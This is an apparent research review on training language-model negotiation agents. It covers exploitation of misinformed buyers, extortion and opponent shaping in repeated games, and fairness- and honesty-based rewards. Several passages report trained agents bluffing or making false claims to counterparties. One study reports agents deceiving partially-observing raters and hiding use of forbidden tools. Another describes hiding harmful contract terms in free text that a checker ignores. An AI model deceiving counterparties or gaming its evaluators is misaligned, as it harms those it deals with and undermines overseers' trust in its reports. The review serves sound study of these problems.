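The seller earns 2.5 more on average by asking for 105, so reinforcement learning makes that price more likely. The buyer's average gain drops by 22.5, and half the sales fall through. The Edinburgh seller's results have the same pattern, with a modest gain for the seller, a much larger loss for the buyer and fewer deals. The seller can learn to ask for high prices without knowing that the buyer is making a mistake, because it tries them during training and the reward reinforces the ones that earn more.

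The Edinburgh reward formula can add to the problem. A sale at 105 earns the seller 45 when the surplus is only 40, so its reward is 1.125 (45/40), more than it could get from any buyer who stayed within the limit.

A partner that learned from its losses would stop accepting 105, and the seller would have to find another way to earn more. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, criticise current agent training for treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment, an assumption that fails once those agents react. A developer can also keep the partner frozen and repair a known flaw, as Liu and colleagues did by blocking seller offers below cost. This applies the repair test for exploitation before training begins. It works only for flaws the developer has thought of, and a limit on prices does not fix a partner that believes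 false claims.

### Firm bargaining in the Yale tournament

Hard bargaining can also be profitable when nobody accepts a losing deal. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which five models bought from and sold to one another and copies of themselves. Every pairing used the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Of those listings, 400 had room for a worthwhile deal, and the table shows how four of the models did on them.

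| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and closed the most deals as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of the gap between its current price and its cost each round, more than any other seller. For a machine that cost 60, this pattern would mean asking for about 182, then 115, then 85. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

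Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining bargaining room in an average round and had the shortest negotiations, but it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. As a seller, it did about as well as GPT-4.1.

These are associations among five models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Models that plan good concessions may also be better at keeping track of limits and offers, which could explain some of their success. The tournament does show that an agent can combine a large share with a high deal rate. A firm opening need not destroy value if the agent then concedes enough to close the sale.

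### When imitation and reinforcement learning conflict

After the imitation training described earlier, Bergemann and colleagues trained their two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation had raised the models' share of the surplus and, in most conditions, reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate rose from 49.3% after imitation to 99.0%. Its share of the surplus in each deal had risen from 39.4% before any training to more than half after imitation, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 40.2%.

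Training the smaller model on its own profit made it easier to exploit as a seller. Where no worthwhile deal existed, it accepted a loss against o3-mini in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the reward. Its profit component was the agent's share of the surplus if it made a worthwhile deal, and zero if it either walked away or accepted a loss. Closing a deal could therefore raise the score but never lower it, even when walking away was the right decision.

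There is also a simpler explanation for the larger model as a seller. After imitation, it closed so few deals that even if it took 68% of the surplus in each, the top of the reported range for sellers, it would have earned only about 34% of the surplus per negotiation. Before training, it earned about 38%. Rewarding it for its own profit was therefore bound to discourage holding out that firmly.

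The smaller model's results as a buyer do not fit either explanation. After imitation, it closed about 70% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in those it closed, an average of roughly 28% per negotiation. Reinforcement learning cut its share to 20.4%, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every deal. Up to 1.5 of the reward's 2.5 points came from correct formatting, working commands and consistent offers, which may have diluted the incentive to seek profit. The Yale experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the Edinburgh result, though it shows that a badly designed reward can fail to produce a strong bargainer.

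### Other training studies

Liu and colleagues found that rewarding an agent for its own profit can raise both its share of the surplus and the rate at which it closes deals. Before training, their buyer took 24% of the surplus in the deals it made and closed 73% of the deals worth making. After training, it took 84% and closed 92%. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but so many sellers walked away that its reward stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and later lowered them again while holding longer conversations that kept the seller from leaving.

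The trained buyer also bluffs. In one transcript it has a budget of $56 for a cologne that costs the seller $23.24. It opens at $10, moves up to $30, and gets the deal by saying "I can go no higher", though it could have paid $26 more. The researchers measured price, deals and budget breaches but not honesty, so it is unclear whether training made the agent bluff more often.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rewarding an agent for profit also led it to create value. The agent had one item to sell to one of three buyers, could not see their budgets, and could send only seven messages. The buyers were frozen copies of a model that had already been trained to bargain, and the simulator rejected any bid above a buyer's budget. Training raised the share of the seller's deals that went to the buyer with the highest budget from 57% to 99.5%, and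 raised its deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8%.

In one case, a stroller accessory cost the seller $18.75. Only two of the three buyers could afford it, with budgets of $25.83 and $38.37, so a sale would create a surplus of either $7.08 or $19.62. The trained seller questioned all three buyers, found the one with the largest budget and sold to it for $32.50, gaining $13.75 and leaving the buyer with $5.87. The seller created more value by choosing this buyer, but it also bargained hard and falsely told the buyer that it couldn't accept less than the list price of $34.99.

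The improvement was smaller in a less familiar market, with five buyers and a wider mix of budgets. There the trained seller earned more per deal than any of the 12 other models but closed only 70.7% of negotiations, compared with up to 96.0% for the others. Some of the extra deals the other models closed earned them little profit but may have been valuable to the buyers.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model about half the size of the Edinburgh one on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, and it also learned to open firmly. When it acted as a buyer, the share of its opening offers below its target price rose from 3% to 78%. The researchers also tested two skills that might explain good results, inferring what the counterparty wants and predicting its next move. Only the second predicted how well the model did. An agent can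 use such predictions to find terms the other side will accept, or to find out how much the other side will put up with.

The self-play result from Edinburgh has a parallel in games where agents divide several kinds of item. Piche and colleagues trained a range of open models to propose splits of hats, books and balls, with each agent rewarded for its own total. If the agents together claim more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims. Suppose the hats are worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the books are worth the reverse. If each agent claims only the items it values more, both get 10. If only one claims everything, it gets 10.5 and the other gets 5. If both claim everything, each gets 5.5, and the total falls from 20 to 11.

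The trained models ended up making greedy claims like these. In this game both agents can see all the values, so neither is misinformed. Rewarding agents for their own profit can therefore destroy value without deception or mistakes, just because each agent ignores the losses its claims cause the other.

### Separating firmness from exploitation

Honesty scores are a poor way to distinguish firm bargaining from exploitation in these experiments. Untrained agents that knew the other side's limit misled their counterparties and still got the smaller share. The salt seller overcharged its buyer, but its messages were as bland as before. A much clearer sign of exploitation is that the agent profits from a deal that leaves its counterparty worse off than no deal.

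By that test, the same firm style can be fair against one counterparty and exploitative against another. On the 200 listings in the Yale tournament where no deal was worthwhile, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time, but it never got a copy of itself to do so. No other model got its sellers to accept a loss in more than 0.4% of these negotiations on average. The sellers that refused o3 faced the same hard bargaining, but those that accepted lost money because they failed to apply their own limits.

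Deals that leave both sides better off are harder to judge. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself, on the same listings. Because Flash tends to concede quickly, it kept about 21 points less of the surplus than the tougher buyer did. The buyers had the same limits in both pairings, so o3 discovered how hard each one would resist. Bergemann and colleagues describe this approach as price discrimination, but in price discrimination a seller discovers how much each buyer is willing to pay. As with GPT-5-mini, the split alone does not show whether Flash misjudged its position.

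The results for Liu and colleagues' first buyer give a rough comparison of weak and competent counterparties. Against the seller it had practised with, the buyer took 84% of the surplus, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4 in the same role, a lead of 40 points. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never met, it took 41%, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4, a lead of 23 points. It kept more than half of its advantage against the stronger opponent, which suggests that it had mostly learned to bargain firmly. The other 17 points depended on the practice seller, either because that seller was weaker or because the buyer had learned its habits. Bargaining firmly also lost the trained buyer some deals. It closed 75% of its deals with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91%.

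## Extortion and generosity in repeated games

Most of these negotiations were one-off. When the same two parties keep dealing with each other, each can reward or punish what the other did last time. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how much an exploiter gains and how much value it destroys.

Suppose two firms trade every month. Each can deliver what it promised (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single month, a firm earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two firms that consider only that month's profit will both defect and earn 1 each. Mutual cooperation creates the most value, a total of 6. Mutual defection corresponds to making no deal, since a firm can guarantee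 itself at least 1 by always defecting.

### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal split on the other. By choosing how often to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, a player can guarantee that, over a long game,

own score − 1 = k × (other's score − 1),

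where the scores are averages per round. The equation holds whatever the other player does and however much it remembers. With k = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its counterparty does. One strategy that achieves this is:

| Last round | Own payoff − 1 | Other's payoff − 1 | Own minus 3 × other's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
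| Only the other defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column measures how far the last round departed from the three-to-one split. The extortioner changes its chance of cooperating by 1/26 of that number. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance falls from 1 (it has just cooperated) by 4/26, to 11/13. Over a long game, its rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, as the equation requires. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof based on this idea.

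Against a counterparty that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages about 3.73 and the counterparty about 1.91. Compared with mutual cooperation, the extortioner gains 0.73 and the counterparty loses 1.09, so the total falls from 6 to 5.64. Always cooperating is still the counterparty's best reply, and always defecting would earn it only 1. Raising k gains the extortioner little more, since its best possible score only approaches 4.33. The counterparty's score then approaches 1, which leaves it almost no reason to cooperate.

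Whether this is exploitation depends on how a competent counterparty could respond. Press and Dyson simulated a counterparty that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score and never considers that the extortioner might change too. In all ten runs they show, with k = 5, the counterparty ended up giving the extortioner the highest possible score. A counterparty that considers that the extortioner might change can refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, until the extortioner accepts a lower k. If refusing would have worked, the extortioner's gain depends on a weakness in the counterparty's reasoning. If the extortioner cannot change its strategy, a competent counterparty would give in as well, and the gain comes from commitment, much as a patient bargainer's does.

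A computer program can be committed in this way. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against programs with fixed strategies. When the game was long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the mutual-cooperation payoff. People may have seen little point in holding out against a program that would not change its strategy.

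### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that enforce a different relation:

3 − own score = k × (3 − other's score).

When k is above 1, the player bears the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff, so Stewart and Plotkin call such strategies generous. For k = 1.5, one such strategy always cooperates after the other player cooperates. It cooperates with probability 1/13 after only the other player defects, and 2/13 after both defect. The table shows the row player's average payoff per round against the column player.

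| | Extortioner (k = 3) | Generous (k = 1.5) | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 1.86 | 3.73 | 1.00 |
| Generous | 1.29 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.57 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The generous player never outscores its counterparty, but no counterparty can gain by exploiting it. A counterparty could average more than 3 only if the generous player did too, which is impossible because their averages can't add up to more than 6. A permanent defector averages 1.57 against the generous player, compared with 3 if it cooperated and 5 if it defected against a player that always cooperates.

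Two extortioners earn only 1 each, because neither can gain three times as much above 1 as the other unless both gain nothing. This limits how far extortion can spread in a population where players copy whoever earns more. Suppose a generous player joins a group of extortioners. It earns 1.29 against each of them, while they earn 1.86 against it but only 1 against one another. In a group of two or three, counting the newcomer, the extortioners earn more on average. In a group of more than four, the newcomer earns more. Hilbe and colleagues give the same threshold, k + 1 (here 4), for another cooperative strategy. In their simulations with a much wider range of strategies, extortion stopped doing well in populations of more than about ten.

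Generous strategies do best in larger populations, provided they are not too generous. Stewart and Plotkin analysed a simpler version of the dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by more. In a population of N players, natural selection favours no other strategy over a generous strategy whose k is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), or about 1.97 for 100 players. A player with a higher k absorbs so much of the shortfall that selection can favour less cooperative strategies.

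Extortion can also last in large populations if the two sides come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, because an extortionate seller never has to trade with another seller. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living in them, with the microbes adapting faster. The hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average, because the microbes adjusted to them. A company that keeps its agent's strategy fixed while customers adapt could be in the hosts' position, although the simulation did not model a market.

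### Why a cooperator must be hard to exploit

The case for combining cooperation with retaliation goes back to the 1980s, when Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won against 14 entries and again in a field of 63. It is the k = 1 case of Press and Dyson's equation because it holds both players to equal scores in a long game. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore the other player in any match, but it won because it earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with every program that would cooperate and lost little to the rest.

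A player that always cooperates creates just as much value with other cooperators as tit-for-tat does, but it also rewards exploiters. Hilbe and colleagues show that extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably when no other strategy is present, because the extortioners gain from exploiting the cooperators. Against tit-for-tat, an extortioner earns no more than 1. An agent that resists exploitation therefore protects third parties as well as itself, because exploiters become rarer when they earn less. An agent that gives way, like the accommodating buyers in the Yale tournament, increases exploiters' earnings and so helps them become more common.

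Tit-for-tat's victories depended partly on the other entrants. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original programs and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays, in which players cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers added the entries from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous strategy finished first and tit-for-tat fourth. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped by accident, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten, since one accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation.

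The largest tournament, with 272 strategies, gives less support to generosity. Strategies that researchers had trained by automated search took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another but appear to have succeeded partly by exploiting weaker entrants. This suggests that an agent trained to raise its own score against a mix of opponents may learn to create value with strong counterparties and take it from weak ones. A high rate of cooperation among the leaders would not reveal that they exploit weaker opponents.

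### Agents that shape what others learn

Agents in training change as they gain experience, so each one's moves affect what the others learn. Training an agent to take this into account is called opponent shaping. An early method, LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings, θ₁, to raise its result V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's settings θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

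V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)),

its result after the other agent's next learning step, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the first agent's behaviour determines what pays for the second. If the first agent starts to answer cooperation with cooperation, then cooperating becomes more profitable for the second, which learns to do more of it. Two ordinary learners end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

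A shaping agent paired with an ordinary learner can profit more by exploiting it. The ordinary learner raises its own score without considering that its partner is steering it, and this is the kind of counterparty that gives in to Press and Dyson's extortioner. The LOLA paper describes its method as a way to exploit a naive learner. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive even when it is another shaper. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

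Later methods dropped the built-in assumption about how the other agent learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had an agent play a long series of games against partners that update between games, and rewarded it for its total over the whole series. They explain why shaping can lead to either extortion or cooperation. Against a naive learner, the agent scores highest by extorting it. But extortion works by making the other side score more when it cooperates, so when two shapers try it on each other, each teaches the other to cooperate more. Two extortioners that keep learning can therefore do better than the 1 each that they would get with fixed strategies.

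Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got the same effect with ordinary reinforcement learning in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were small sequence models, which can adapt to a partner within a single game of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. In a separate test, a new agent trained against an adaptive agent with frozen weights learned to extort it by exploiting its ability to adapt.

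### Shaping with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, were the first to test shaping with language models. They used two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and lowered the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4. One copy learned after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, learned only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes. When both copies were ordinary learners, each earned 1. With a shaper, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. During training, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped.

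This outcome is worse for the victim than extortion by a fixed strategy, under which a counterparty that cooperates fully still gets a payoff above 1. The shaped model could have secured 1 by always defecting, so it ended up with less than it would have had with no deal, which a competent counterparty would not have accepted. The weakness was in how the model learned, and a test of its bargaining ability before training might not have revealed it.

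The same method created value when doing so served the shaper's interest. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, so many hunt hares instead. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its partner averaged 3.96 each. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, its partner's score rose from 1 to 2.86.

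Piche and colleagues aimed for mutual gain without changing the payoffs. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which uses each move's "advantage", meaning how much better it turned out for a player than that player's usual result. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the method reinforces a move in proportion to

A(own) + β × (sum of own earlier advantages) × A(other),

where β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a move costs the agent 1 and gains its partner 3, and β is 0.5. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so training makes the helpful move more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help a partner when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have not.

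The researchers tested the method in a game in which two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, one agent values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, and each knows a different half of the information that determines who has which value. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Each earns an average of 50 per round if the coins always go to whoever values them more. The table compares agents trained on their own profit, agents trained on the sum of both rewards, and agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

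| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | Own profit | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own profit | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own profit | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards create almost all the possible value with each other, but a selfish partner earns nearly twice as much from them as from other selfish agents. Advantage Alignment removes most of that extra gain, though agents trained with it lose some value when they play each other. They also still exploit agents that always cooperate, taking more than their partner in deals worth 82 in total instead of nearly 100.

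Piche and colleagues then trained new agents, rewarded only for their own profit, against frozen partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to profit by making false claims about the hand-ranking that sets the coins' values, such as that scissors beats rock, which the larger model accepted. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most. The training is not yet reliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a different model family broke down.

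### Where the model stops applying

Reciprocity protects an agent only from exploitation it can detect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know the payoffs and see every defection. In the coin game, the researchers reveal both agents' information and demands after each round, so the other agent can discover a lie in time to punish it. The buyer who expects a machine to be worth 130 and pays 95 believes the split is even and sees no reason to retaliate. If the buyer never discovers the mistake, dealing with the same seller for years would not help.

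The prisoner's dilemma also fixes the possible outcomes in advance. Agents can create value only by cooperating, not by discovering new terms such as early delivery. An agent could play the repeated game perfectly and still be poor at finding better terms.

Real markets have more than two participants, who can talk to one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents shared reports about one another's behaviour, and the group increasingly withheld cooperation from an agent that kept defecting. The experiment also included two defectors that praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still earned more than these two because the honest agents cross-checked reports. Some weaker models defected and then reported that they had cooperated, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

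## Rewards and training partners that favour value creation

If rewarding an agent for its own profit teaches it to overcharge confused buyers, a developer can try a different reward. The table scores four sales of the machine under the own-profit reward and three alternatives. The fair reward is the seller's profit minus three-quarters of the difference between the two sides' gains. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted this reward from a theory of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.

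| Deal | Own profit | Joint surplus | Product of gains | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery at 80 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| Standard delivery at 95, buyer expects 130 | 35 | 40 | 175 | 12.5 |
| Standard delivery at 105, buyer expects 150 | 45 | 40 | −225 | 7.5 |
| Early delivery at 95 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 30 |

A reward based on the seller's own profit ranks both exploitative sales above early delivery. A reward based on joint surplus ranks early delivery first but scores the other three sales equally, so it gives the seller no reason to stop overcharging. The product of gains and the fair reward both rank early delivery first, the fair price second and the exploitative sales last.

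A simpler reward is the seller's profit plus w times the buyer's gain. Early delivery then scores higher than both exploitative sales once w exceeds about 0.43. But the price only moves money between the two sides, so the seller still earns more reward by raising the price if w is below 1, and by cutting it, even below its own cost, if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, the reward is the joint surplus and the price makes no difference. The product and the fair reward avoid this problem because, for given terms, both are highest when the two sides gain equally.

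These scores use the machine's true value to the buyer. If the program instead used the value the buyer believes it has, the sale at 95 would appear to give each side 35, for a product of 1,225, and the sale at 105 would appear to give each side 45, for a product of 2,025. Both exceed the 900 for early delivery. A reward based on customers' satisfaction or stated values would therefore encourage the agent to inflate their expectations. In a simulator, the developer can use the true values because the developer assigns them, but with real customers somebody has to estimate them.

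### Counting the counterparty's gain

A joint-surplus reward works well between agents that share it, but the coin-game agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way lost heavily to a selfish partner. In the machine example, early delivery scores 60 whether the price is 66, which leaves the seller only 1, or 130, which leaves the buyer with a loss of 5. The reward protects neither the principal nor the counterparty, so it best suits agents whose principals share the proceeds, such as two divisions of one company.

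Rewarding an agent with the product of both sides' gains gives it a reason to protect both gains. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers a model towards the Nash solution, the deal where this product is largest, and notes that this deal leaves neither side worse off than with no deal. A training program has to enforce that condition separately, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If a machine that costs the seller 110 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer sells for 105, each side loses 5 and the product is +25.

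The product also doesn't require both sides' gains to be in the same unit. If a program records the buyer's gains in cents instead of dollars, every product grows a hundredfold, but GRPO divides by the spread within each group of negotiations, so the training signal stays the same. With a joint-surplus reward, the same change would give the buyer's gains a hundred times as much weight as the seller's.

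Researchers have mostly used the product to measure deals rather than to train agents. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses it to identify deals that are both efficient and fair. At full efficiency, this means each side gets at least about 28% of the surplus. Across 160 tasks, Claude came close to full efficiency 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time, but each reached deals that were also fair only about 8% of the time. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show that training on the product would achieve it.

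*From Chats to Markets* also describes a weakness in any reward based on payoffs. In one test, a scripted buyer offers the full asking price but adds an extreme clause to the contract's free text, such as a right to refunds for a century. The program that checks the deal reads only the structured terms. An agent trained on such a program's scores could learn to write good structured terms while putting harmful ones in the free text.

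Chawla and colleagues tested agents trained on the fair reward with human partners. The agents were small neural networks that divided books, hats and balls with a partner in written conversation. Some were trained to maximise their own points and others to maximise the fair reward. Each practised against a model that imitated people, an agent trained on the fair reward, or an uncompromising agent trained on its own points. Each then negotiated with about 100 people, though none had trained with people. The table counts failed talks as zero.

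| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitates people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Fair | Uncompromising | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |
| Own points | Imitates people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Own points | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Own points | Uncompromising | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |

In negotiations with people, the fair reward raised the two sides' combined points from 10.72 to 11.67 on average. It did not detectably lower the agents' own scores, because people so often walked out on the selfish agents. When the agents played one another, however, selfish agents that had not practised against an uncompromising partner tended to exploit the fair ones.

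Other rewards take fairness into account without calculating the counterparty's gain. In *FairMarket-RL* (2025), a simulated market, a language model scores how fairly each seller treats buyers and how evenly the sellers share the market, and the program adds these scores to profit. Such a judge can penalise a price that looks high, but it could not distinguish the two sales at 95 by price alone. Hua and colleagues compare the agent's result with a reference agreement for each scenario. Their reward rises most steeply near that agreement, so going far beyond it adds less. This weakens the incentive to take more from a vulnerable counterparty, although the counterparty's loss still doesn't affect the reward.

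### A floor under the counterparty's result

Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising an agent for accepting deals beyond its own walk-away price. A developer could extend the penalty to deals beyond the counterparty's. Suppose the seller of the machine loses λ points for every unit the buyer loses. At a price p above 100, its reward is

(p − 60) − λ(p − 100).

The seller still gains by raising the price if λ is below 1. If λ is above 1, the best price to charge a buyer who would accept anything is 100, which gives the seller 40 and the buyer nothing. The penalty therefore prevents the sale at 105 but pushes the price of the sale at 95 up towards 100. It would still have discouraged the most obvious harm in the Edinburgh training study, where buyers on average paid more than the item was worth to them.

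*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that no training signal can reliably secure fair deals, so software should enforce the limits when the parties make the deal. But two of the studies it cites found near-equal splits after changes to training or market rules, so the evidence shows only that training doesn't guarantee fair deals. A check at signing can guarantee them if it uses the right limits. The seller's agent usually doesn't know the buyer's limit, so the buyer's software is the natural place for the check. It can't detect when the buyer has overestimated the machine's value.

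### Rewarding honesty

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained agents to avoid creating false beliefs. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, which has or lacks each of five features. A language model estimates what the buyer believes before and after the conversation, and the seller's deception score is

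(error in final beliefs − error in initial beliefs) / number of the seller's messages.

This score correlated with people's ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Reinforcement learning to minimise the deception score produced a model that scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. But its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since an honest seller loses visits that depended on a false belief. A milder method, imitating a filtered set of conversations, reduced the deception score to 0.25 and left task success at 0.52.

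The formula does not penalise a seller for staying silent about a buyer's mistake. If the buyer already expects the machine to be worth 130 and the seller says nothing, the buyer's error does not change and the score is zero. Correcting the buyer would make the score negative, which counts in the seller's favour, but would also cost the seller 15 in profit. If the reward included both the score and the profit, the seller would learn to correct the buyer only if the better score outweighed the lost profit.

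Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested the seller with a naive buyer that had no reason to suspect deception. It is not known whether the seller would stay honest with a sceptical or dishonest buyer.

An agent can also learn to deceive the judge. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), raters saw only part of what an agent did. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks, and in one task some agents hid their use of forbidden tools. The paper's method brought the rate close to zero. In a role-playing task, the resulting agent always admitted its errors, and the model that scored its answers gave it low marks for doing so.

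Using one model as both the training judge and the final evaluator makes this kind of gaming harder to detect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) lists this as a limitation of one of its rewards. The study found that honesty training made a model lie less often, and that rewarding successful deception could make lies more convincing without clearly making them more frequent. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both how often a model lies and how convincing its lies are.

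Agents can be perfectly honest with each other and still reach a bad outcome. In the coin game that Piche and colleagues used, agents trained to maximise their own profit truthfully told each other which of them valued the coins more, and then both demanded all the coins.

### Partners that refuse bad deals

In the experiment with people, the agent that created the most value had trained against an uncompromising partner, with a reward based only on its own points. Its combined score was 12.09, compared with 11.91 for the best fair agent, a difference well within the margin of error.

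Chawla and colleagues suggest that the partner's refusals taught the agent to make concessions, since both sides scored zero if they couldn't agree. In one conversation, a person valued a single book at 10 points and everything else at nothing. The agent first asked for the book and a ball. It then proposed taking the ball and two hats, which gave it 7 points and the person all 10.

The same mechanism works in the machine sale. Suppose the practice buyer knows the machine's value and refuses to pay more than 80 for standard delivery. The seller then earns nothing by asking 95 or 105 for standard delivery, 20 by selling it at 80, and 30 by offering early delivery at 95. Early delivery is now the most profitable of these offers for the seller, as well as the one with the highest product of gains, so the reward doesn't need to include the buyer's payoff.

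However, practice against competent buyers only makes overcharging unprofitable during training, and does not teach an agent to treat weak buyers well. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, it may discover that some customers accept a price of 105.

A mixture of weak and competent partners is not a complete answer either. Suppose the seller can charge 105 for standard delivery, which only misinformed buyers accept, or 95 for early delivery, which everyone accepts. If it can't tell the buyers apart, it earns more by charging 105 only when more than two-thirds are misinformed. If it can tell them apart after a few messages, it earns the most by overcharging the misinformed buyers and offering early delivery to the others. Training with varied partners would then teach it to look for weak counterparties.

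Varied partners make it harder for an agent to rely on the quirks of one opponent. Tabacof and Joglekar tested their sellers against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model like the training partners, and against Claude Sonnet 5. One small model, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved by 0.050 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But it scored 0.175 higher against the OpenAI buyer than against Claude, while other versions of the same model had gaps of 0.032 to 0.079. Averaging the results for the two buyers would have hidden how much the improvement depended on the familiar model family.

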